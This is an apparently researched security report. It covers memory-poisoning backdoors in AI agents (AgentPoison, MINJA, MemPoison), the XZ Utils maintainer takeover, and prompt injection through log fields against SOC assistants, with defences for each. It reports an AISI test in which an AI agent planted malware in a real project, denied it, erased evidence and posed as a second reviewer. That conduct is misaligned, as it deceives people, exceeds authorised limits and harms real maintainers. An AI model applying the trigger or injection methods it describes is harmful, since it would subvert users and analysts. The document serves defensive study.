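An attacker may need only a conversation with an agent, or a web page that it reads, to plant a backdoor in its memory, whereas planting one in a model's weights takes poisoned training data or control of a checkpoint.

### How a note resurfaces

The harness usually starts each session with an empty context, so it has to keep information for later sessions outside the model. In many memory systems, a language model picks out the facts worth keeping from a conversation and rewrites them as short notes. The system then computes an embedding for each note, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. When a new request arrives, the system computes an embedding for the request, finds the few nearest notes and adds them to the context.

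Suppose that in March, Ana asks her assistant to move a meeting and mentions that she is bringing a lunch without nuts because Tom is allergic. The system discards most of this and stores "Ana's colleague Tom is allergic to nuts." In May, Ana asks the assistant to order a cake for the team. Her request doesn't mention Tom or nuts, but a request about food for colleagues is close in meaning to a note about a colleague's allergy. The system therefore adds the note to the assistant's context, and the assistant orders a cake without nuts.

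The agent would use the note in the same way if an attacker had supplied it.

### From write access to ordinary questions

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker who could add entries directly to the agent's store and inspect the model that computes its embeddings. They searched for a trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it into an otherwise empty region, where the attacker's entries are the nearest. The agent still retrieves ordinary entries for requests without the phrase.

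The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical records agent. The agents retrieved a poisoned entry for 82% of triggered requests, and 63% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish. The attack success rate given in the abstract, over 80%, is closer to the retrieval figure. The poison rate was below 0.1%, and normal performance fell by less than 1%.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access to an agent's memory. It targets agents that save past requests, and the reasoning behind each answer, as examples for later requests. The attacker is an ordinary user who words questions so that the agent itself saves false reasoning, for instance that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When somebody later asks about the first patient,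 the agent finds these examples, repeats their reasoning and may return the wrong prescription. The trigger is the patient's number, which the victim would type anyway.

On average, 98.2% of the injection attempts worked, and 76.8% of the victims' test questions then produced the attacker's reasoning. But the memory stores were empty or nearly empty at the start, which helped the attacker. In one of the two medical datasets, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% in the other medical dataset and in online shopping. MINJA also assumes that all users share one store.

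### An entry that survives rewriting

Both attacks relied on the agent storing text almost unchanged. A memory system that selects and rewrites what it stores can break them by dropping a meaningless trigger, rewording it, or putting the trigger and the payload in separate notes. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to get past this filtering and rewriting through conversation alone.

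The method searches for a trigger that resembles a name, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text. It also links the trigger and the payload in one coherent statement, so the memory system is likely to keep them together. As in AgentPoison, the embeddings of requests with the trigger have to be close to that of the poisoned note and far from everything else. The attacker finds the trigger using a freely available embedding model, and the triggers usually worked on other embedding models too.

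Wang and colleagues tested a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. Each started with 2,000 harmless notes, and the attacker normally added one note. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three agents, including results from the researchers' reruns of the older attacks.

| How the agent stores text | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it arrives | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
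| A-Mem (linked notes) | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem (structured records) | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The comparison puts MINJA at a disadvantage, since it was designed to plant 10 or 15 records for each target. Even so, selective memory clearly weakened the older attacks, though its designers probably meant it to keep notes tidier rather than to improve security.

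The backdoored agents' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within four percentage points of the clean agents', so users would be unlikely to notice a change. However, the researchers did not report a false-trigger rate, and a rare false trigger could easily fail to appear in 100 test questions per agent.

One defence tested against the attack discards notes whose wording is improbable according to a small language model. With this filter at its strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71% because the filter also removed useful notes. A second defence paraphrases both the notes and the requests. The attack succeeded 77–89% of the time against it, since paraphrasing tends to preserve names.

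In a test on Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, the attack's success depended heavily on the model behind the agent. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models and 71% of the time with GPT-5.4. It succeeded only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the poisoned note in 20% of attempts. In an earlier test, where a separate memory system wrote the notes and Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. These results suggest that a careful model helps more when it decides what to store than when it judges a note it has already retrieved, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

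MemPoison still has a weakness that MINJA doesn't, because the attacker has to get its trigger, an invented name, into a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the name in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise, or choosing a trigger that suits the victim's habits. In a shared workplace assistant, the attacker could also type the name directly.

### Why a patient attacker would want this

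The BRICKSTORM intruders had to hide a program and keep it running. A poisoned note is a sentence or two in a database of similar sentences. It runs no process and opens no connection, so monitoring tools have nothing to detect until the agent acts on it.

The note also outlasts the usual clean-up. A security team can end the session, reset the passwords and rebuild the machine, but it will probably restore the agent's memory because users want it back. A replacement model may well follow the note too. MemPoison succeeded 82–95% of the time with each of seven models used to write the answers.

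Wang and colleagues also ran up to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue after planting the note, while the memory system merged, updated or forgot entries. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Forty rounds might be only a few days of work for a busy assistant, so nobody yet knows whether such a note would still work after a year.

An attack without a trigger fades faster. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a harmful instruction to one tool result and tracked the agent's later tasks with five memory systems. When they tuned the wording to each system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 9–46% of later tasks of the same kind. In a harder test, with mixed tasks and about 48 earlier sessions of ordinary conversation in memory, it did so in at most about 5% of tasks, and in none for one system. The harmful instruction had to compete with all the other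 notes. With MemPoison, by contrast, the agent still retrieved the attacker's note for more than 95% of triggered requests when the memory held 7,000 harmless notes.

An attacker who can wait may need only a low success rate per task. In the harder test, the most vulnerable system, Memora, carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of runs.

### Is it malware?

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages: getting the prompt into the context, overcoming the model's refusals, exploring the surroundings, persisting, receiving new orders, spreading, and achieving the attacker's goal. They sort 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 into these stages.

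The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what happens after the injection. None of the three attacks from 2023 persisted or spread, whereas 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 covered at least four stages. A defender who only filters incoming text addresses the first stage but has no plan for a malicious note already stored in the agent's memory.

But no attack in the collection covered more than five stages, and many of the 36 were researchers' demonstrations rather than crimes. Remote control is the largest gap. Malware like BRICKSTORM receives new commands throughout an intrusion, but only two of the 36 attacks did this through prompts alone. In one, a false memory made ChatGPT keep fetching instructions from a page the attacker could edit. Other attacks used a prompt to run code and then installed ordinary malware, which carried out the rest of the attack. That combination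 is probably more practical for an APT.

An APT studies its target before breaking in, while promptware does so only once inside, if at all. Brodt and colleagues list only one promptware attack that explored its target from the inside. Promptware is also less reliable than ordinary malware, because the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next.

MemPoison doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between poisoned documents, which matter only when a request retrieves them, and poisoned memories, which affect every later conversation. MemPoison's note is a memory, but the agent retrieves it only when the trigger appears. The note is less reliable than a memory that is always in the context, but much harder to find by watching how the agent normally behaves.

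### Recording where each memory came from

The text of a note may not show where it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page during research and saves a summary in its own words. When the user asks about backups weeks later, the agent recalls the summary, which by then looks like its own work, and follows it by sending the user's data to an attacker.

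*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every note in an agent's memory and records which earlier material it came from. If a note descends from an untrusted source, the agent can still read it but can't use it to justify a sensitive action, such as sending money. In a scripted test of three attacks, signatures alone stopped only one, because a rewritten note carries the agent's genuine signature. Adding the record of descent stopped all three. In a test with a live model, the agent sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it, though so few trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 16%.

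The checks add less than a millisecond per operation. The main difficulty is deciding how much influence counts as descent. Influence can weaken with each rewriting, so catching a note after five rewritings takes a much lower threshold than catching it after one, and a lower threshold also restricts more harmless notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties on untrusted sources can exclude legitimate evidence.

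MemLineage also trusts whatever a user types. This makes sense for a personal assistant, but in a shared one, an attacker using a colleague's account would be trusted too. Investigators could still use the record to see whose account the note came from.

### Separating users and reviewing new notes

Giving each user a separate store removes the shared memory that MINJA depends on. But the agent then can't use what it learns from one user's tasks to help another, which is a major reason for sharing a store. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account, though they didn't test this. Separate stores also don't protect against a poisoned web page that the victim asks the agent to read.

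Reviewing notes before the agent stores them could stop both routes, but automatic reviewers make many mistakes. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen requests for MINJA attacks. With instructions written for one kind of attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious requests in a medical dataset but none of 135 in online shopping. With general instructions, it caught 123 of the medical requests and 53 of the shopping requests, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical requests.

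A person could approve each note instead. Brodt and colleagues rate the inconvenience as moderate and point out that people make errors. A reviewer would have little reason to reject a plausible sentence containing an unfamiliar name. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted notes separate and admitting them only as structured entries with little authority. This would make memory safer but less flexible. For example, the agent could remember a supplier's address but not a rule about whom to pay.

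### Rolling back

Deleting a poisoned note may not be enough, because the agent may have written new notes based on it. Yang and colleagues found such notes in all five memory systems. In their tuned attacks, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned material retrieved at least one of these later notes.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole memory from before the attack removes the poisoned note and its copies, but also every useful note written since. After an intrusion as long as the average BRICKSTORM case, that would be more than a year of notes. The team also has to know when the attack began, so it needs a log of every write to memory that reaches back that far. If it also had a record of which notes each note was derived from, like MemLineage's, it could remove only the poisoned note and whatever came from it.

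Some memory systems mark a note as invalid instead of deleting it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still act on such notes, using outdated company policies rather than an attacker's text. Two of the five memory systems returned the invalid policy and ranked it above its replacement, though one did so only after the researchers changed its default setting. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out invalid notes before retrieval reduced it to zero. An application can do this only if the memory system exposes the invalid mark, which Zep, one of the five, does not.

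*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakening suspicious notes gradually while strengthening the rest, which takes less computing than constant audits. A gradual method does less damage to a harmless note that looks suspicious, but it gives a real backdoor more time to work.

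## Software maintainers persuaded to accept a backdoor

AI agents run on a lot of ordinary software, and often only one or two volunteers maintain a program that thousands of companies depend on. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program and when to release a new version. An attacker who wins a maintainer's trust can reach everyone who installs the next version, however carefully those users check their agents' settings and memories.

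The best-documented case concerns XZ Utils, a set of free data compression tools that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a maintainer, then released a version with a backdoor. During a test in July 2026, an AI model spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a different open-source project, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

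### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) reconstructs the case from public mailing lists and code records. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years, largely alone and without pay. In October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change, and more followed.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts began to complain. "Jigar Kumar" objected that Tan's changes were waiting too long for approval, and "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained part of the project. In early June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Kumar kept pressing him, asking why the change of maintainer had to wait. By the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was practically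 a co-maintainer already.

The complaints made Collin's overwork a public problem, and Tan was the obvious person to help. Kumar and Ens left almost no trace anywhere else, so many researchers suspect that the same people ran their accounts and Tan's, but nobody has proved it.

By early 2023, Tan was adding changes to the project directly, and in March published a first release. Tan also became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs malformed input to make them fail. That summer, Tan got the service to test XZ without a feature that the backdoor later relied on.

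### A login that took half a second too long

Tan released the first backdoored version on 24 February 2024 and a second on 9 March. Several Linux distributions had modified their remote login server in a way that made it load XZ's compression library. Once loaded into the server, the backdoor checked incoming connections for commands signed with the attacker's secret key and ran any it found without requiring a login.

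Only a signed command could activate the backdoor, and nobody could produce one without the key. The chance of triggering it by accident was therefore practically zero, even with extensive ordinary testing.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring something else on a test version of Debian. He noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He also remembered some odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ's library and then to the release, and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first backdoored version came out. The backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

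Nobody has identified Jia Tan. People suspect a state was responsible because the preparation was long, the cryptography was skilled, there was no quick profit, and no slips connected the name to a real person. Most of Tan's changes carry a Chinese time zone and a few carry an eastern European one, but anyone can change a computer's time zone. A company that sells governments access to computer systems would also fit the evidence.

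### Why the checks passed

The backdoor had to pass several checks to get into a Linux distribution, starting with review by another maintainer. Tan could add changes without Collin's approval, and a reviewer would have seen little anyway, because Tan had hidden the payload in test files. A compression library needs damaged and unreadable samples to test its error handling, so a few more looked normal.

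The project's public commit history records every change to the code, but it did not include the instructions that extracted the payload from the test files and built it into the library. Tan put those instructions only in the release archive, the packaged source code that distributions download. Such archives routinely contain automatically generated build files that are not in the repository, so even someone who compared the two would have expected differences.

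Distributions then checked the archive's signature. Tan had signed it with the same key as earlier releases, and the signature correctly showed that a maintainer had made it. Miasma's malicious packages passed their checks for much the same reason.

Many developers' own tests would also have missed the backdoor. The build process added it to the library only when someone was building a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package, so a programmer who compiled XZ by hand to investigate a problem would have got a clean copy.

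The new version caused errors in Valgrind, the memory-checking tool, and Fedora's packagers noticed. Richard Jones, who worked on the Fedora package, later said that Tan had been in contact with him for weeks to get the new version accepted, and that they had worked on the errors together. The errors were evidence of the backdoor, but the packagers raised them with Tan, who had written it and who gave them a plausible explanation and a new release.

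Review, signing and the bug reports all depended on Tan's honesty at some point, but Freund's measurement didn't, because he was timing the program and had no reason to care who had written it.

### An AI model tries the same approach

The first-hand account of the 2026 test is *Incident Report* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI set agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do.

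AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, most during one agent's long campaign.

That agent had failed to solve the exercise inside the simulated network. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it then searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found an unrelated project whose name matched a keyword. It concluded that a machine in the exercise would automatically install updates from this project, so a backdoor in the project would give it control of that machine.

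The agent researched the people behind the project and used their past activity to estimate when the maintainer would be online. It then submitted a change that fixed a real bug and also contained hidden malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who was looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the malware and posted a public warning. The agent denied it and rewrote the record of its change to remove the evidence. It also used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to post that she had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The agent's reasoning, which Willison (2026) quotes from AISI's technical report, shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so the comment would look like independent feedback. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its verification.

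In NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, Demir says that the two accounts' replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked his conclusion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. Running the code gave the agent brief access to the environment, so isolating it also protected Demir.

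AISI learned of this separately on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. They had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

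### Did the model know its targets were real?

The agent's reasoning was inconsistent. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes it ruling out real-world harm as "completely off the table" and later concluding that the consequences were "genuine", though it still carried on with the attack.

After reading the published instructions, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. This view has some support, since AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly given them the wrong instructions, which made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

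Follow-up tests published in October weaken the loophole explanation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it could harm them but continued. When Anthropic restarted the run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The company called the incident "a serious failure of alignment", according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

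In the original test, Mythos 5 acted against real targets in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These results are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

### What such a deception costs

Whoever was behind Jia Tan had to write useful code for two years, answer messages and, if the suspicions are right, run several other identities. The cost of such skilled work limits how many projects an attacker can target at once. The agent in AISI's test did its own research, wrote the code, invented supporters and replied to objections without anyone directing it. An attacker with such a model would pay for computing time instead of salaries and could approach many maintainers at the same time.

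*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) had already proposed that a widely used list of threats include the use of AI-generated messages to manipulate maintainers on a mass scale and over a long period. It gives XZ Utils as the model for this attack.

Within hours, the agent asked a stranger to trust its two new accounts, but Tan had done a great deal of useful work before making any requests. An AI agent can write useful patches, but nobody has published a test of whether one could keep up a false identity for two years without a slip.

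The test also provides little evidence of what APTs do now. No state was involved, the developer's hacking filters were off, and the agent picked its target by mistake. An APT would choose its target more carefully and would probably abandon an identity once somebody exposed it, whereas the agent replaced its malware twice after Demir and others caught it.

### How often people are deceived

Two cases are too few to show how often such deception works, and nobody has measured it for maintainers. The closest large body of evidence comes from companies that send fake phishing emails to their own staff.

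*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports the most careful trial, in which more than 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds after clicking a bad link. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

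One reason is that most people closed the training page within a minute. Those who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but they chose to complete it and may already have been more careful.

The content of the email affected whether people clicked far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once.

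In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis got a similar result with 12,511 people at an American financial technology company. Training had no significant effect on how often people clicked or reported an email. Click rates rose from 7% for easy lures to 15% for hard ones.

Language models make convincing lures cheaper to produce. In a late 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had an AI system research each person online and write them a personal email. The AI-written emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. In a 2025 study by Heiding and Lermen, AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. The 54% and 11% figures are not comparable, because the emails and the people were different, but both studies show that a model can write effective phishing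 emails without an expert.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to Jia Tan's method. In this small experiment, participants had long text conversations with a human operator or a language model, without knowing which, and then received a request. Compliance was 46% when the model asked and 18% when the human asked. The researchers were studying romance scams, and a maintainer deciding whether to accept code has more to check than someone chatting with a friendly stranger. Still, the result is evidence that models can build trust over time, in addition to writing a good first message.

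### Comparing these rates with DASH

The DASH simulations gave each attack on the trained analyst a 5% chance of success. That is within the range of click rates at UC San Diego Health, but the overlap doesn't show that the figure is realistic, because the two numbers measure different things. DASH's 5% is the chance that the attacker compromises the analyst, whereas a click on a link is an early step, after which the employee may notice the mistake or another control may stop the attack. An analyst trained to be suspicious might do much better than a typical hospital employee, or might not, given how little training achieved at UC San Diego Health.

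The UC San Diego Health results also show why a single low rate is misleading when an attacker is patient. If ten independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and a fixed percentage doesn't describe how people's caution changes between them. Someone who has just caught a fake email will be more careful for a while. Someone like Collin, who has worked with a helpful colleague for a year, will probably become less careful with each exchange. Training people to look for suspicious links wouldn't have helped him.

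### Two people for every release

A project can require two maintainers to approve and sign each release. That rule would have forced Tan to get Collin's signature on the archive. Collin could have built his own archive from the repository and compared the two, but he might have signed without checking, since he trusted Tan and had little time.

The two-person rule assumes that the two people are independent. An account called Hans Jansen contributed code that the XZ backdoor used, and later asked Debian to adopt the new version. If Jansen and Tan were the same attacker, as many suspect, making Jansen a maintainer would have satisfied the rule. AISI's test showed how quickly an agent can invent a second person who agrees with the first. A project should count approvals only from people whose standing doesn't depend on each other's recommendation, though many small projects don't have two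 such people.

### Rebuilding the release from its source

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets the same program, down to the last bit. Independent volunteers can then rebuild a program and check that the published copy contains nothing extra.

Comparing the volunteers' builds would not have caught the XZ backdoor if they had all started from Tan's release archive, because they would all have built the same backdoored library. To catch it, they would have had to make the archive themselves from the public repository, which lacked Tan's hidden build instructions. Without those instructions, the payload would have stayed inactive in the test files. Distributions can get the same protection by building directly from the repository.

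An attacker could respond by putting the instructions in the repository, where anyone could see them and they would stay in the history. This would make the attack riskier, but it could still succeed if nobody read them. A major advantage of the defense is that it works the same way no matter who made the release.

### Checks outside the conversation

If a known colleague sends an unusual request, a phone call to a number already on file can reveal an impostor, because the attacker controls only one of the two channels. A call would have helped against the stolen Telegram account in the UNC1069 case, but not against Jia Tan, who was an invented identity. A video meeting would have made that deception harder in 2022, but it would prove less now that fake recruiters use AI-generated faces and North Korean IT workers disguise their voices in interviews.

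When a contributor's identity is invented, maintainers can still check the contributor's claims against the code itself. Demir stopped arguing with the two accounts and ran the change in isolation, so the result did not depend on their assurances. Fedora's packagers might have found the backdoor if they had asked someone other than Tan to explain the Valgrind errors. A project could let the author of a change help investigate a problem with it but require someone else to confirm the cause.

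Making reporting easy also helps. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022). Training employees after they clicked didn't make them more resistant, but employees who could report suspicious emails with a button detected new campaigns quickly as a group. Many people can miss an attack as long as a few notice it and someone acts on their reports. Freund and Demir were both outsiders to the projects they protected, and both could post their findings publicly.

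### Support for overstretched maintainers

Collin handed over control because he was exhausted and Tan was the only person offering regular help. A company that depends on a project can pay its maintainer, lend an engineer whose employment it can verify, or fund outside reviews of releases. Any of these would have weakened the argument that XZ needed Tan. But a paid maintainer with nobody to consult can still trust the wrong person.

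Maintainers also need someone to consult when strangers pressure them. In April 2024, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, reported a series of emails calling for an urgent update to a popular project. The senders asked to become maintainers of the project, though they had little previous involvement in it. The foundation recognised the similarity to XZ and gave none of them access. A volunteer working alone would have had no colleagues to help judge those emails.

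Distributions can also limit the damage a deceived maintainer can cause. The XZ backdoor could reach the login server only through a chain of libraries that the server hardly needed. In February 2024, shortly before Freund's discovery, a developer had proposed removing the crucial link in that chain, and some researchers think this made Tan hurry. Without that link, the backdoor would have been confined to a compression library that received no outside connections.

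## Log text written to mislead security analysts and their AI assistants

Unlike Jia Tan, who had to win over a maintainer, an attacker can mislead a security analyst without contacting them, because analysts read logs that contain text attackers wrote. A web server's log records the page a visitor asked for, the name of the visitor's browser and any username typed into a login form. The visitor's computer supplies this text, so an attacker can put anything in it.

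The analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and logs and decides which to escalate. Many SOCs now use an AI assistant to read and summarise the logs. The assistant's harness copies log entries into the model's context, including any text an attacker has placed in them. Misleading the assistant this way is a form of indirect prompt injection. One request to a public website can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

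### From a log field to a closed alert

A fictional freight company has a website where customers can look up their shipments. An attacker sends the lookup page a request containing database commands, a common attack called SQL injection, and the page returns the company's customer list. In the request's field for the browser's name, the attacker has put characters that look like the end of the log entry, followed by a note that appears to come from the security operations center (SOC). The note describes the request as part of an approved security scan.

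The database commands trigger a high-severity alert. The assistant reads the alert and the log entry, then writes a summary for Marta, the analyst on duty. The summary describes routine traffic from an approved scan and recommends no action. Marta has 60 more alerts to review before morning. Approved scans do trigger this alert every few weeks, so the summary is plausible, and she closes the alert.

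Nobody has altered the log. Besides the attacker's note, the entry contains facts that the server recorded itself, including the size of its reply, which was 40 megabytes. A normal lookup returns a few kilobytes. If Marta had opened the entry, she would probably have noticed both the huge reply and the message to the SOC where the browser's name should be.

### Four kinds of injected text

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text misleads an assistant. Each test used 200 artificial log entries: 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless. They injected text into one field of every attack entry and had GPT-4o mini either classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted an injection as successful if the model classified the attack as harmless, omitted it or played it down in a summary, or advised against acting on it.

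The researchers tried four kinds of text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a SOC administrator
- an imitation of the log's structure, with a fake ending and a verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

Direct orders never worked in classification and worked at most 15% of the time in the other two jobs. They are the best-known form of prompt injection, so developers have had plenty of time to train models against them. The fake encoded orders failed in every test, but they were plain text with a label in front, so we can learn little from their failure about text that really is encoded. There was no test without injected text, but these failures partly make up for that because they show that GPT-4o mini could recognise the attacks when the added text had no effect on it.

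The other two kinds worked much better. The table gives their success rates under four set-ups, which the next part explains.

| Injected text | Job | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Classify | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summarise | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority | Recommend | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
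| Imitated structure | Classify | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure | Summarise | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure | Recommend | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model chooses what to mention and how serious to make it sound, so it can mislead the reader without stating anything false. The researchers counted no explicit verdicts of "benign" in the summaries behind the 96% figure, so a program that searched for that verdict would have missed them all. The count may be slightly off, since the example printed in the paper describes the entry as classified as benign.

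### Where each defence failed

With labelled fields, the harness puts each log field between tags and tells the model that everything inside is untrusted data. This cut the success rate of false authority in classification from 68% to 15%. It hardly affected imitated structure, except in summaries, where the attack still worked 75% of the time, probably because the defence relies on tags, which the attacker can also write.

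The keyword filter keeps the labels and also replaces suspicious phrases before the model sees them. It did well against imitated structure in summaries and recommendations. But compared with labels alone, false authority succeeded somewhat more often in classification and recommendations, and the success rate of direct orders in summaries rose from 5% to 15%. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since most of these rates are uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points. The filter may also have removed wording that would have made the model suspicious.

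A filter that deletes such text without flagging it also discards useful evidence. No real browser includes a note to the SOC in its name, so finding one there should raise the alert's severity.

Restricted answers also keep the labels, but limit the model's output to a few fixed options. This stops the attacker's wording from reaching the analyst, but a model that the false note has already misled will still pick the harmless option. In classification, false authority worked more than twice as often with restricted answers as with labels alone. The researchers think the forced choice pushed doubtful cases towards "benign". They didn't test the filter and restricted answers together.

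Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with restricted answers. That average includes the two kinds of text that mostly failed, which an attacker would soon stop using. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average falls from about 50% to about 24%, and the keyword filter does about as well as restricted answers.

### How far these numbers apply

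GPT-4o mini came out in 2024 and is far weaker than the models available now. The study's researchers wrote a simple program to predict the model's behaviour from earlier publications. The program predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but the actual rate was zero. The GPT-4o mini figures could be just as wrong for a model from late 2026.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on summarising an email inbox that contained an attacker's messages. Five of the models sent the attacker money at least once. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did so often, while the GPT and Claude models and the newer of two Gemini models largely resisted. This is encouraging, but an unexpected payment is a fairly obvious warning sign. The note in Marta's log contains only a false explanation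 and no instructions for the assistant, which may make it harder for a model to reject.

Real logs also differ from the artificial ones. Logging software may cut off long fields or change special characters, which could break an injection or help it. In these tests, the model also read one entry at a time, whereas an assistant investigating an incident would usually read many. The other entries might contradict the false note, or the note might affect how the assistant interprets them.

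An attacker trying out different wordings wouldn't see the summaries, but could notice whether the company blocked the attack. Each attempt is a risk for the attacker because it stays in the log, where an investigator can search for it until the log expires. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, the log had expired.

### Separating the attacker's words from the server's

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, distinguish the fields in cloud storage logs by who writes them. The provider records the time, the network address and the credential used, while the client supplies file names and the name of its software. They recommend shortening the client's text, neutralising special characters and marking it as data before a model reads it. The code that groups related events should never use the raw text.

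Manivannan and Alharthi's own system investigates intruders who touch a decoy, a fake storage folder that no employee has any reason to open. Intruders who can write to the decoy can put instructions to the investigating AI agent in file names. The prototype groups events using only the provider's fields, but it has none of the other protections. Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge this and consider the missing protections necessary before production use.

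The results for labelled fields show that marking text as data isn't enough by itself. A stronger rule would limit what the attacker's text can justify. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields behind any verdict that an alert is harmless, and forbidding it to recommend inaction unless a program can check the evidence. For Marta's alert, the only evidence of an approved scan was the browser's name. A program could have looked for the scan in the company's own schedule, found nothing and kept the alert open.

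### An intrusion test in which nobody breaks in

The attacker in Marta's case used the injected note only to stop an escalation. Companies usually ask penetration testers to try to get into a server or steal a password, and an ordinary test like that on the assistant's server and accounts would have found nothing wrong.

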